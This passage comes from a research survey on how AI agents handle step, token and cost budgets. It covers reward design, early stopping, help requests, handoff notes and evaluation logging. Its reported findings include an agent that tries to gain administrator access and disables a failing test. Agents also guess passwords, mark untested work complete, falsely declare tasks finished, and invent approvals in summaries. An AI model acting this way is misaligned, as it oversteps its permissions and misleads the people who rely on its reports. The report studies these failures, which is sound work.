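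Allowing overspending isn't enough by itself, though. Rate allows it and did about as well as Trunc, while Linear-Mag did much worse. Trunc's shorter runs also make training faster. Lamb and colleagues gave each method the same number of training updates, not the same amount of computation, so Trunc might close some of the gap if it could use the computation it saves.

### Why a harsh penalty can cost successes

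Gate-Neg generally had the highest natural compliance, but its mean regret was 6.00 points, compared with 3.33 for Gate. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the penalty may make agents hesitant near the limit.

A simple calculation shows why it could. Suppose an agent has one step left of its ten. It can end the task unfinished and earn 0, or submit code that has a probability p of completing the work and closing the task. If the code fails, the agent will need an eleventh step and go over budget.

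Under Gate, the expected reward for trying is p, the chance of success, so an agent should try whenever it has any chance. Under Gate-Neg, the expected reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only if p is above one half. An agent with a 40% chance of success should therefore quit, even though it would have succeeded four times out of ten.

This caution gains little if the harness stops the run at the limit anyway. If nothing stops the run and each extra step costs money, the operator may prefer an agent that quits early. Gate-Neg didn't always comply, and Lamb and colleagues say that anyone who needs a strict budget should still enforce a cutoff.

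### What the trained agents did differently

Agents with step budgets learned to make more tool calls in each step. With a budget of 10, the 9B models trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made about 1.9 calls per step in the runs they finished on time. With a budget of 32, they made 1.5 to 1.6. The prompt advised all the models to combine calls, but the model trained on success alone made only about one per step at every budget.

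In one BabyAI run with a budget of seven turns, the agent estimated that its route would take at most five. It sent a block of seven moves in one turn and finished in four turns. Sending moves in blocks is risky because the agent sees nothing between moves, and one invalid move cancels the whole block.

The agents usually spent more steps or tokens when the stated budget was larger, especially on hard tasks. This suggests they were using the number itself and hadn't just learned to be brief. The evidence is weaker for tool calls, which changed comparatively little with the stated budget, though agents made many more of them on harder tasks.

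The training also carried over to budgets the models hadn't seen. The 9B model trained with budgets of 10 to 29 steps kept its advantage in tests with budgets of 4 to 36. On harder AppWorld tasks, some of which used unfamiliar apps, it also did better than the untrained model and the one trained on success alone.

The test furthest from training was ASTRA, a set of 3,116 personal-assistant tasks involving email, calendars and contacts. The agents had 2 to 14 steps, so most of the budgets were tighter than any in training. Agents trained with the better budget-based rewards generally stayed ahead. This is more encouraging than Lin and colleagues' attempt to train models to forecast costs, where the forecasts transferred poorly between environments. But Lamb and colleagues had converted ASTRA to AppWorld's Python interface and kept most of the instructions, so the agents faced new tasks in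 a familiar format.

### Can training on success undo good pacing?

Training on success alone may even remove the useful habit of making more than one tool call per step. With a budget of 15 steps, the untrained 9B model averaged 1.45 tool calls per step in the runs it finished on time. After training on success alone, it averaged 1.03.

Singh found a larger loss with time budgets. The model, Qwen3 4B, had to combine a set of numbers to reach a target within a limit of 1 to 40 seconds. A simulated clock converted tokens to seconds, and the prompt regularly included the time used and the time left. Before training, the model solved 15% of the puzzles and answered later when it had more time, with a correlation of 0.79 between answering time and budget.

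After training on correct answers alone, the model solved 55% of the puzzles, but the correlation fell to −0.01. It took more than four times its budget on average and never gave an answer to 42% of the puzzles. When training added a bonus of up to 0.10 or 0.15 points for good timing, the model still ignored the time limit. With a bonus of up to 0.30, the correlation rose to 0.90, but the model solved only 17% of the puzzles.

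Singh concludes that none of the rewards could produce both good pacing and high accuracy. But the accuracy figures count late answers, so the comparison favours models that ignore the limit. A model that stops within the limit has less time to think, so it will solve fewer puzzles. Budget utility would be a fairer measure.

The rewards may also have been too lenient. Singh's original reward gave half a point for a correct answer at twice the budget, the same as Linear-Mag does. With the timing bonus, a correct answer got at least a full point no matter how late it was. Singh reports no results for a reward that, like Gate, gives nothing for a late success. The tasks and training methods differ too much to be sure that this explains the disagreement, but a stricter reward would be the first thing to try.

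### Small models and short runs

Lamb and colleagues tested only two sizes of one model family. Each agent learned to manage one resource in one environment, so none had to balance a step budget with a token budget. The budget also stayed fixed during a run, whereas in practice a user may extend a deadline or the cost of a tool call may change.

The budgets were also tiny. The largest token budget was 5,186 tokens, about 2% of the tokens GPT-5.4 used in its median run on SWE-bench Verified in the forecasting study. On a long task, an agent may need to drop a line of work, compact its context or ask for more time, and training on 30-step tasks gives it little practice at any of these.

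Lamb and colleagues also didn't test the running count without the advice on saving each resource, so their results, like those for the Budget Tracker, don't show whether the count alone would be enough.

### What AI developers disclose

Some developers of much larger models use related rewards, although they mostly train for levels of effort. According to Lamb and colleagues, Moonshot AI trained a separate version of Kimi K3 for each effort level, using a reward that drops abruptly at a limit. Gate-Neg is based on this reward. Moonshot then trained a single model to imitate the separate versions. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reports nine versions, one for each of three effort levels in general, agentic and coding work. At launch, K3 used maximum effort by default, and Moonshot promised in *Kimi K3* (2026) to add low and high settings later.

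DeepSeek gives more detail in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The prompt states an effort level b from 1 to 100, and the reward falls as the model writes more reasoning tokens, up to a maximum deduction. Before that maximum, the deduction is k(b) × ℓ/L, where ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L is a reference length, and

k(b) = k₀ × e^(−(b − b_min)/τ)

Here b_min is the lowest effort level used in training, k₀ is the penalty at that level, and τ sets how quickly the penalty shrinks as effort rises. Raising b by τ cuts the penalty to about 37% of its previous value. DeepSeek applies this penalty to both single answers and multi-turn agent tasks.

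The exponential makes the best reasoning length rise linearly with the effort setting, at least in a simplified model. A model that maximises its reward should keep reasoning until the expected gain from another token equals the penalty for using it. DeepSeek assumes that this gain shrinks with reasoning length ℓ in proportion to e^(−ℓ/s). Setting the gain equal to the penalty and taking logarithms shows that the best length rises by s/τ tokens for each extra point of effort. If s is 10,000 and τ is 25, raising effort from 50 to 75 adds 10,000 tokens.

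Results were less consistent in actual agent runs on two coding benchmarks. The model's average output rose with every increase in effort in all three harnesses tested. Its success rate improved overall, but sometimes plateaued or dipped as effort increased.

Other developers have published less about their training. Raschka notes in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that OpenAI hasn't published how it trains its effort settings. Thinking Machines Lab says it puts an effort level in the prompt of its Inkling model and adjusts the penalty for each token to match, but it doesn't give the formula. NVIDIA trains Nemotron 3 Ultra for a medium-effort mode and for hard limits on reasoning. Software can end the model's reasoning at a chosen number of tokens and have it write the final answer.

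An effort level differs from a budget because it doesn't specify how many tokens the model can use or how many are left. A model set to effort 50 may write less than it would at 100, but it could use tokens sparingly from the first step and still hit a cap halfway through an edit.

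## Do agents stop, ask for more or hand over work in time?

Agents often don't stop, ask for more or hand over work in time. When experimenters gave coding agents obstacles that only a person could remove, a third of the runs used all 80 steps, although the agents had on average seen enough to stop by about the eighth step. A tool for requesting help prevented most of this waste. Notes left by one agent save the next one a lot of effort, but the improvement in its chance of finishing the task is much smaller. No controlled test has yet shown that telling an agent its remaining budget makes it better at asking for help or handing over work.

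### Choosing how to use what is left

An agent near a limit can carry on, finish a smaller version of the task, stop and report, ask for a larger budget, or hand the work to another agent or a person. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case in which a model can either finish its reasoning or give up and defer to a fallback, such as a person or a stronger model. A correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth 0, and giving up is worth an amount r between the two. The model should give up once its chance of answering correctly falls below r.

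A small probe that reads the model's internal activity estimated that chance. Phi-3, a small model, normally answered 16% of a set of olympiad problems correctly. When the rule stopped nine answers out of ten, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for simpler stopping rules.

For an agent, carrying on also costs money. Let p be its chance of finishing, V the value of the finished task, c the cost of the remaining work and F the net value of the best alternative. The agent should carry on if

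pV − c > F

Money already spent doesn't appear in the rule, because no choice recovers it. Suppose a complete bug fix is worth $20 and the agent has these options:

| Choice | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Further cost | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on within the budget | 40% | $20 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Finish a smaller fix | 90% | $8 | $1.00 | $6.20 |
| Ask for a larger budget | 70% | $20 | $9.00 | $5.00 |
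| Hand over to a stronger agent | 80% | $20 | $10.50 | $5.50 |
| Stop and report | 100% | $1 | $0 | $1.00 |

The smaller fix is the best choice here. Carrying on would be better only if the chance of success, p, were above (6.20 + 4)/20 = 51%, so the decision depends heavily on p, which agents estimate badly. Halfway through the research runs described earlier, models were on average 77% confident of success, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. An agent with that confidence would value carrying on at $11.40, but at a 31% chance of success it would be worth $2.20.

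The rule also leaves out the value of finding out more. If a ten-cent test would show whether the full fix is nearly working, the agent should run the test before it chooses.

### Stopping runs that look hopeless

Lin and colleagues turned their replayed forecasts into a stopping policy that ends a run the first time the model's forecast is "impossible". The policy would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

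| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped | False-abort rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

Lin and colleagues define the false-abort rate as the share of checks on successful runs at which the model wrongly answered "impossible". The published rates are probably too low, because the totals seem to include checks on failed runs too. Each model has about 1,280 checks in Warehouse, ten for each of its 128 runs, but only 64 of those runs had a reachable target. Counting only the checks on those 64 runs would double GPT-5.2's Warehouse rate from 13.8% to about 27.5%.

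Warehouse also accounts for 545 of the 562 false aborts and for every model's largest savings. On SWE-bench, no model wrongly gave up at any check, and the savings ranged from 7% for Qwen to 51% for Gemini. These results are encouraging, but they come from only 64 runs per model.

None of these figures includes the tokens used to ask the model for a forecast, because Lin and colleagues left forecasting during live runs to future work. In the earlier ten-step example, asking after each of the first nine steps would send 180,000 tokens in addition to the 190,000 that the run itself sends. Caching would make this much cheaper, since cached input costs a tenth of the normal price according to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026). But the operator would still pay for forecasts on every run, including those that don't stop early and so save nothing.

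Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, do count the cost of monitoring. Let E be the cost of all the runs without monitoring, A the spending that early stopping avoids, M the cost of monitoring and f the share of successful runs that the monitor wrongly stops. From their definition of cost per solved task, it follows that monitoring lowers this cost only if

A > M + fE

Suppose 100 successful runs cost $1 each, and a $4 monitor saves $12 of work. If the monitor wrongly stops 5% of those runs, it and the lost runs cost $9 in total, which is less than the $12 saved. At 10%, the total is $14, so the monitor loses money.

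Liang and colleagues trained small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, as monitors, using past coding runs labelled by whether they eventually succeeded. The monitor reads the agent's three latest steps, first at step 5 and then after every third step. They compared it with larger models that read the same text. The table shows results for 425 runs by GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Verified.

| Monitor | Monitoring cost | Failed runs stopped | Successful runs kept | Change in cost per solved task |
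|---|---|---|---|---|
| StopLoss | $0.44 | 5.0% | 99.0% | −4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $4.18 | 14.3% | 90.8% | +8.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $12.90 | 24.4% | 89.5% | +38.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $33.20 | 20.2% | 91.8% | +116.8% |

The Luna monitor comes closest to an agent judging its own progress, and it made each solved task more expensive. This doesn't show that the policy from Lin and colleagues would also raise costs, because the large monitors reasoned at high effort before each judgment and Liang and colleagues counted cached text at full price.

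StopLoss saved more on SWE-bench Pro, where runs cost more, but sometimes by giving up many successful runs. With Luna as the agent, it cut the cost per solved task by 24% and lost 28% of the successful runs. An operator with plenty of interchangeable tasks might accept that loss, but one who needs a particular bug fixed probably wouldn't.

The value of stopping an agent early also depends on how the saved budget is used. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) points out that if a monitor only detects that a task is hard, screening tasks before the agent starts is better than stopping it after 20,000 tokens. Stopping partway makes more sense if the harness can detect that the current attempt has gone wrong and spend the remaining budget on a fresh one.

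Some runs should end early because the work is already done. *Termination Lag* (2026) measures when a coding agent's patch first becomes correct, to find how much stopping then could save. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at early points, such as its first edit or first test result, and found that the code already passed the official tests in 61 of 181 cases. The agent couldn't see those tests, though, so it had no simple way of knowing that it could stop.

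### Asking for help

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added obstacles to solvable bug-fixing tasks, such as making the source folder read-only. By step 5 of one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had failed to edit a file, found that the folder belonged to the administrator account and failed to change the permissions. It then kept retrying, tried to gain administrator access, disabled the failing test and stopped only when its budget ran out.

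Across eight models, when an obstacle required outside help, the agent gathered enough evidence to recognise this in 98.6% of runs, but 33.5% of runs still used up the budget.

Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a tool that ends the run and sends a person a ticket asking for help. The share of runs that used up the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The share in which the agent tried something unsafe after seeing enough evidence, such as guessing a password, fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. Agents without the tool could already stop by submitting their work as unverified, so the tool may have helped mainly by making it clear that not finishing was acceptable.

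The tool didn't help every model. Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used it, and a few agents asked for help with faults that a retry would have fixed. For Qwen, a monitor in the harness worked better. It prompted the agent to review its remaining work when signs of an obstacle appeared. With the monitor, task success after the obstacle was gone was 21.8%, up from 7.6%.

These agents needed help with a broken environment, not a larger budget, so the results only suggest that agents might ask for more budget if they had a tool for it. Requests also use up a person's attention. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) treats that attention as a separate budget. It tells agents how many optional questions they may ask and refuses any more. Confirmations required by policy don't count toward the limit.

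*Agent in a Bottle* gives some idea of how much a larger budget would help. When the experimenters let runs continue past the original cap of 5 million tokens, some agents improved substantially, but most runs still fell short of what the underlying model could do by answering directly. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished also has no reason to ask for more tokens. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ignored a warning that its view of a file was incomplete, answered 49 items out of millions, and declared the task complete with about 4.95 million tokens left.

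### How compaction and resets work

When the context window fills up, the agent can continue only if the harness frees space. Compaction does this by replacing earlier messages with a summary written by the model. The agent can then continue the task, but it loses whatever the summary leaves out, such as the exact wording of an error or the reason it rejected an approach.

In a context reset, the agent writes down the state of the work and the next steps. The harness then clears the whole context and starts a new agent, which continues the work using only those notes and the files on disk. Anthropic used resets to counter context anxiety, but found that they also made its harness slower and more complicated and increased its token use.

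Both methods require the model to choose what to keep before it knows what it will need. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a platform that avoids this by storing a complete log of the session outside the context window. The agent can later retrieve any part of the log, for example to reread the events that led up to an action.

Newer models seem to keep more useful information. On BrowseComp, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its compaction budget, while Claude Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same set-up. Anthropic attributes the gains to better choices about what to remember, but the newer models may also be better at searching.

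The notes that Claude models kept while playing Pokémon are a clearer example. Sonnet 3.5 mostly wrote down what other characters said. By step 14,000 it had 31 files, two of them nearly identical, and had only reached the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had ten organised files, including a list of lessons from its mistakes, and had won three gym badges.

### Running out in the middle of a feature

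*Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* lists the failures that Anthropic's first harness for long coding jobs, from November 2025, was meant to fix. Agents tried to build too much at once and ran out of context partway through a feature, leaving broken, undocumented code for the next session. Agents in later sessions saw how much already existed and declared the whole project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them from start to finish.

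The harness uses a different agent, called the initializer, for the first session. According to notes from the AI Engineer conference, it turns a broad request, such as building a Slack clone, into a list of features, each marked as passing or not. It also creates a progress file and a setup script. In each later session, an agent reads these files, works on one feature and leaves the code in a clean state. The agents also tested their work in a real browser, according to ZenML's summary.

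With this arrangement, an agent needs to know less about its limits. If it saves working code after every feature, it loses at most one feature to an unexpected cutoff. In later sessions, it can also use the list to tell whether the work is finished, rather than relying on its impression of the code.

The weak point is that the agent marks its own features as passing. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that agents tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre, so its newer harness has a separate agent test the application. The two agents agree on what counts as done before coding starts, and one stage had 27 criteria. Even the testing agent needed several rounds of adjustment, because it would find real problems and then justify approving the work anyway.

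### What a handoff note needs

The structured notes in KC and Budathoki's study list the changed files, the last change, and the last test command the agent ran with its result. They also cover what remains uncertain, what might have to be undone and how to verify the finished work. Without this information, whoever takes over the work can see that a file has changed but not why, or whether the change worked.

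A request for help also needs to describe the obstacle, what the agent has tried and what would allow the work to resume. The tickets in the study by Chen and colleagues nearly always named the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% only partly described the agent's progress and what it had verified. A language model graded these tickets, and no person tried to finish the work from them.

A note can also add things that aren't true. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, checked summaries for permissions and restrictions that the record of the run didn't support. Invented approvals appeared in only 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of another's, but they could do harm. When Chu replaced them with neutral text in 120 replayed runs, the number of runs with unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7. Chu chose this analysis after seeing the data, and the drop was smaller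 in a later set of 48 runs, from 17 to 11.

### Can another agent finish the work?

KC and Budathoki tested this directly by giving a second agent the same half-finished code at each of their 181 interruption points, along with one of four accounts of the earlier work. Each cell shows the share of tasks solved, then the median number of events (agent actions and tool outputs).

| Second agent | Code only | Summary | Structured note | Full record |
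|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 46.4%, 99 | 51.4%, 53 | 50.8%, 55 | 52.5%, 41 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.5%, 49 | 44.2%, 33 | 43.6%, 39 | 49.2%, 21 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 34.3%, 175 | 43.6%, 123 | 44.8%, 125 | 49.2%, 73 |

Notes cut the second agent's work by 20% to 46%. Their effect on success was smaller, and statistically significant only for Devstral. The success rates include the 61 cases in which the code already worked and the second agent only had to avoid breaking it. In the 110 cases with unfinished work and no earlier damage to repair, agents with only the code succeeded 14% to 24% of the time, and the best account raised this to 24% to 28%.

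Structured notes did no better than free-form summaries overall. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, found a clearer benefit from structured notes, but they compared the notes with the most recent part of the transcript, cut to the same length. With GPT-5.4 as the successor, the share of tasks that met every requirement was 44.7% with the recent transcript, 52.1% with structured notes and 57.9% with the full history. Much of the notes' benefit probably came from covering the whole run, because the recent transcript often omitted relevant earlier events. In the coding part of this test, the successor only had to write a progress report, not finish the code.

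A stronger model that takes over a task may do better with less information. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost, which includes the weaker model's work.

| What the stronger model received | Claude pair | GPT pair |
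|---|---|---|
| Full transcript and edited code | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 |
| Weaker model's summary and edited code | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 |
| Edited code only | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 |
| Original task, with a fresh start | 79.2%, $0.90 | 83.7%, $0.51 |

(Ganz and colleagues didn't rerun the fresh starts. They used the stronger model's usual success rate and added the cost of the abandoned work.)

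So when a struggling agent hands over to a stronger model, it may be best to discard the first agent's work. But when the stronger model went first, the weaker one did better with the full transcript. Haiku solved 65.6% of tasks when it continued from Opus's full transcript and 60.9% when it received only the edited code. This may explain why the full record was so useful in KC and Budathoki's study, where the successors were small open models, two of them similar in size to the first agent.

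### Summaries of summaries

A very long job needs many handovers, and the losses can build up. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured this with 56 small text games whose rules the player has to work out. An agent told nothing fails, but one given all the rules in a 300-character note nearly always wins.

Liu compared a single agent that played eight rounds with a chain of eight agents that each played one round and left a 300-character note for the next. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, most chains had reached the level a single agent reached after about four.

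To find out why, Liu changed what the agents could read. On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, the chain scored 1.65 out of 5 in the later rounds. The score rose to 3.47 when each agent could read the full record of earlier rounds before writing its note, even though the next agent still received only 300 characters. Giving the next agent the full record instead of a note raised the score to 4.29, about the same as the single agent's 4.24. So most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one, and none came from changing agents.

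Choosing the ten worst games probably exaggerates the effect, because some of those low scores will have been due to bad luck. Across all 56 games, the single agent's advantage was 0.64 points, and notes written from the full record recovered 0.39 points of that.

Liu attributes this to notes containing only what their writers have understood. If a rule takes several rounds to work out, no agent in the chain sees enough to discover it, and none passes on the puzzling observations that would have revealed it. Asking for a different kind of note helped little, but allowing 1,500 characters instead of 300 helped much more, raising the score to 3.83.

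Repeated compaction can cause the same problem, because each new summary draws partly on the last one. Liu recommends storing the raw record and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. That was easy in these short games, but the record of a week-long coding job may not fit in any model's context window. The writer would then have to search it for the relevant parts.

### The untested countdown

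None of these experiments varied what the agent knew about its remaining budget. Chen and colleagues varied the tool for requesting help. KC and Budathoki chose the interruption points themselves and had the first agent's model write the notes from the event log, so they measured how useful the notes were but not whether an agent would write them in time. The closest evidence is the negotiation study by Sehgal and colleagues, in which agents that saw the seconds remaining closed far more deals, though closing a deal means finishing the task rather than handing it over.

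To test directly whether seeing the remaining budget helps agents hand over work, researchers could give two groups of agents the same budget and the same tool for leaving a note. One group would see its remaining budget, and the other would see an unrelated line of text of similar length. A second agent would then continue from whatever each run left behind. If seeing the budget helps, the second agent should finish more tasks, or finish them with less work, when it takes over from the first group.

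After the run has stopped, the harness can also have a model write the note from the event log it keeps, as KC and Budathoki did. This avoids the timing problem, because the interrupted agent doesn't have to save part of its budget for the note.

### Budgets that pause the run

Anthropic's session budgets, like the one used in Avilla's ten-cent market survey described earlier, go further by making the cutoff reversible. When spending reaches the cap, the platform pauses the session and keeps its files, tools and conversation. It can also notify a supervising program, which can raise the cap. If the cap goes up, the agent resumes the interrupted turn without a new message.

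With this kind of budget, the agent doesn't need to know its cap, track its spending, stop in time or write a handoff note to avoid losing work, because the same agent continues with the same context. The operator has to set the budget when the session starts, since it can't be added later.

An agent that can pause still has reasons to know its limits. A full context window still needs compaction or a reset. Pausing doesn't help with a deadline, and if the agent pauses halfway through changing an outside system, such as a customer database, the system stays half-changed until someone decides what to do.

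The pause also means that the supervisor, rather than the agent, has to estimate what the rest of the task will cost, and the supervisor may have little information to base that on. When the market survey paused, the agent had written none of it, and nothing in the log showed that finishing would cost another $1.71.

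## How is a budget failure told apart from a failure at the task?

Experimenters can tell a budget failure from a failure at the task by recording why each run ended and rerunning the same tasks with a larger budget. If the harness stops an agent at 100,000 tokens, the agent might have finished at 110,000 tokens or never. It may be unable to do the task, it may have wasted tokens on a task it can do, or the cap may be too low however carefully it works. A single success rate from a capped test counts all three as the same failure, although better pacing would fix only the wasted tokens.

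### Cut-off runs as censored observations

Statisticians call an observation censored when they know only that a value lies beyond some point. For example, if a medical study ends while a patient is still alive, the researchers know only that the patient survived at least that long. Runs stopped by a token cap are censored in the same way. Let T be the number of tokens a run would need to solve its task, with T infinite if it never would. We learn T when a run succeeds, but if it is stopped at a cap of B tokens, we learn only that T is greater than B.

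Suppose s of n runs succeed, c are cut off by the budget cap, and the rest end in wrong answers. If those wrong answers would still be wrong without the cap, the success rate without it would be between s/n and (s + c)/n.

*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) describes an experiment that gave models school mathematics problems from GSM8K and a calculator that sometimes returned wrong values. Nemotron 3 Ultra answered correctly in 83.1% of 1,000 runs. Another 79 runs hit the 50-step limit, and 49 stopped without an answer. Among the runs that produced an answer, 95.3% were correct.

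The lower percentage counts every cut-off run as a failure, and the higher one leaves those runs out. Neither is the model's accuracy without a step limit. Leaving the runs out would give that accuracy only if they were as likely to succeed as the others, but runs that reach a limit are often the ones already going badly. Even if all 79 step-limited runs had gone on to succeed, accuracy would have been 91.0%, with the 49 unanswered runs still counted as failures.

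The same problem affects measurements of people. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, uses successful human attempts to estimate how long its tasks take. Its estimates would be higher if it treated a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that the task takes longer than X hours (METR, 2026). It left failed attempts out because people often failed for unrelated reasons.

### Two agents with the same score

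Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks. Each task has a cap of 100,000 tokens, which the agents don't know about.

| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong answer with tokens left | 45 | 5 |
| Cut off at the cap | 5 | 45 |

Both score 50%. Without the cap, Agent A would score between 50% and 55%, and Agent B between 50% and 95%.

The experimenters now run the cut-off tasks several more times with a million tokens. Agent A solves one of its five, and Agent B solves 35 of its 45. For each of those 35 tasks, they check the successful run that used the fewest tokens to see whether the original cap was too low. On 15 tasks, Agent B sometimes succeeds with fewer than 100,000 tokens, so the cap was high enough. On the other 20, every successful run uses at least 100,000 tokens. The same is true of the one task that Agent A solves.

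| Likely cause of failure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Unable to do the task | 49 | 15 |
| Poor pacing | 0 | 15 |
| Cap too low | 1 | 20 |

Better pacing would not help Agent A, but it could help Agent B complete up to 15 more tasks. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some of the successes that used little of the budget may have been luck.

### What to record about each run

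The most useful thing to record is why the run ended. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached its cap of 2.5 million tokens in 19% of its failed attempts at Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The other 81% failed with tokens left, so a higher cap could have prevented at most 19% of the failures.

Some runs end because of a technical fault. On a chemistry task, Adeniji and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b scored 52% across all runs, but 97% in the runs that the server handled correctly. The server had often failed to recognise the model's tool requests and returned them as plain text, so the overall success rate alone would make server faults look like failures by the model.

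The harness also needs to record how much budget was left. In *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026), the harness received token counts but didn't store them, so the researchers inferred usage from elapsed time. The fastest runs known to have used all 8,192 tokens took about 65 seconds. The researchers concluded that any run that finished sooner had used fewer tokens. This was true of 72% of the agent's runs on one task and 75% on another, assuming the server never ran faster than it did in the 65-second runs.

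The log should record the agent's claim that it has finished separately from the grader's verdict, because agents in the file-review tests often made this claim falsely even when they had enough tokens.

Unfinished work may still be usable, as the handover study by KC and Budathoki showed. Continuing to work can also make a good answer worse. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers per run and scored each run by its best answer. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Grading the work at several points would show whether a run failed for lack of budget or because the model abandoned a correct answer.

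When each task is run only once, variation between runs can be mistaken for an effect of the budget. Adeniji and colleagues tested Nemotron on 30 problems with different limits on steps and on tokens per reply. It solved 21 problems in the first set of runs, which allowed 50 steps and 1,024 tokens per reply, and 27 when allowed 25 steps and 4,096 tokens. The higher score isn't good evidence that longer replies helped, because two repeats with the original limits also scored 27. Across all 18 sets of runs, 59 of the 71 failures were runs that never finished.

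### What benchmarks tell the agent

Some benchmarks give agents detailed information about their limits. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes an earlier test on very hard mathematics problems. The prompt states that the conversation ends at one million tokens and that the model must submit an answer in its next message once it reaches 660,000. This makes a run less likely to end without an answer. But it can also hide a budget failure, because a wrong answer forced at 660,000 tokens looks like a mathematical error unless the log marks it as forced.

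*When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026) shows that raising a step limit can make a model appear to fail by exceeding its budget instead of by answering wrongly, with little change in accuracy. Its agents answered questions by searching a stored memory. The researchers took runs that had made exactly two searches under a low step limit and repeated them with up to six steps. They scored the full set of runs against a budget of two searches, both before and after substituting the repeated runs. For Qwen3-8B, wrong answers within budget fell from 38.5% to 9.6% of runs, while runs over budget rose from none to 37.7%. Final accuracy rose by only 1.7 points.

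Other benchmarks hide the budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) doesn't tell its security agents their cost or token limits. The experimenters can therefore calculate the success rate at any lower cap from the same runs, by counting only the successes that stayed within it. This works because an agent that doesn't know its cap has no reason to behave differently under a lower one. If agents know their budget, experimenters have to run each budget separately, because an agent may plan differently with $1 than with $50.

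In *Agent in a Bottle*, the log can show whether an agent used its budget-tracking tools. The benchmark counts an output token as two uncached input tokens and a cached input token as a tenth of an uncached one.

### Larger budgets in APEX-Accounting

Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, tested five models at budgets of $1, $5, $10 and $50, converted into tokens at each model's prices. The prompt states the total number of tokens, and the harness updates the number left at every step. An agent that runs out gets one more turn to submit, and scores zero if it doesn't. The benchmark, which Mercor built with Ramp, has 160 bookkeeping tasks set in ten invented companies. A grading model checks each answer against an average of about 14 yes-or-no criteria, so a partly correct answer earns partial credit.

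The table shows how many tokens $1 bought and how many percentage points each increase in budget added to the score.

| Model | Tokens for $1 | $1 to $5 | $5 to $10 | $10 to $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 71,420 | +30.4 | +6.3 | +6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74,070 | +11.2 | −0.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 185,180 | +5.4 | −0.5 | +4.2 |
| Grok 4.5 | 208,330 | +3.5 | −1.8 | +1.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 645,160 | +4.1 | +0.5 | 0.0 |

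Fable's score rose from 11.8% at $1 to 55.2% at $50, while Muse Spark scored 47.2% at $1. Price explains some of the gap at $1, which bought Muse Spark 645,160 tokens, nine times as many as Fable. With 714,280 tokens, which cost $10, Fable scored 48.5%, close to Muse Spark's score at $1. But price doesn't explain everything. GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the same number of tokens as Fable at $1, yet Fable scored zero on 38.8% of tasks, more than three times the share for any other model. Fable may need more tokens to do these tasks, or it may pace itself worse.

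Within each budget, the pattern tended to reverse, and models scored lower on the tasks where they spent more. Benchek and colleagues call this an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in combined data reverses within each group. The most likely explanation is that hard tasks use more tokens and still get lower scores. But they caution that this is only an association, because they set the cap but didn't control how much a model spent on each task. *BeyondSWE* (2026) reports that coding agents' success levelled off or fell at high token use, and attributes the wasted tokens to repeated exploration and failed repairs. That may be right, but here too, harder tasks alone could produce the same curve.

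Every model attempted every task at all four budgets, so the gains in the table don't have this problem. But they combine the effect of having more tokens with the effect of knowing it. In a separate test, three models scored slightly higher with a disclosed cap of 5 million tokens than with no limit. Benchek and colleagues suggest that a visible limit pushes a model to commit to an answer. They didn't test a hidden cap, so the cutoff itself might have helped by ending runs before the agent spoiled its answer.

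### How far scores move with the limit

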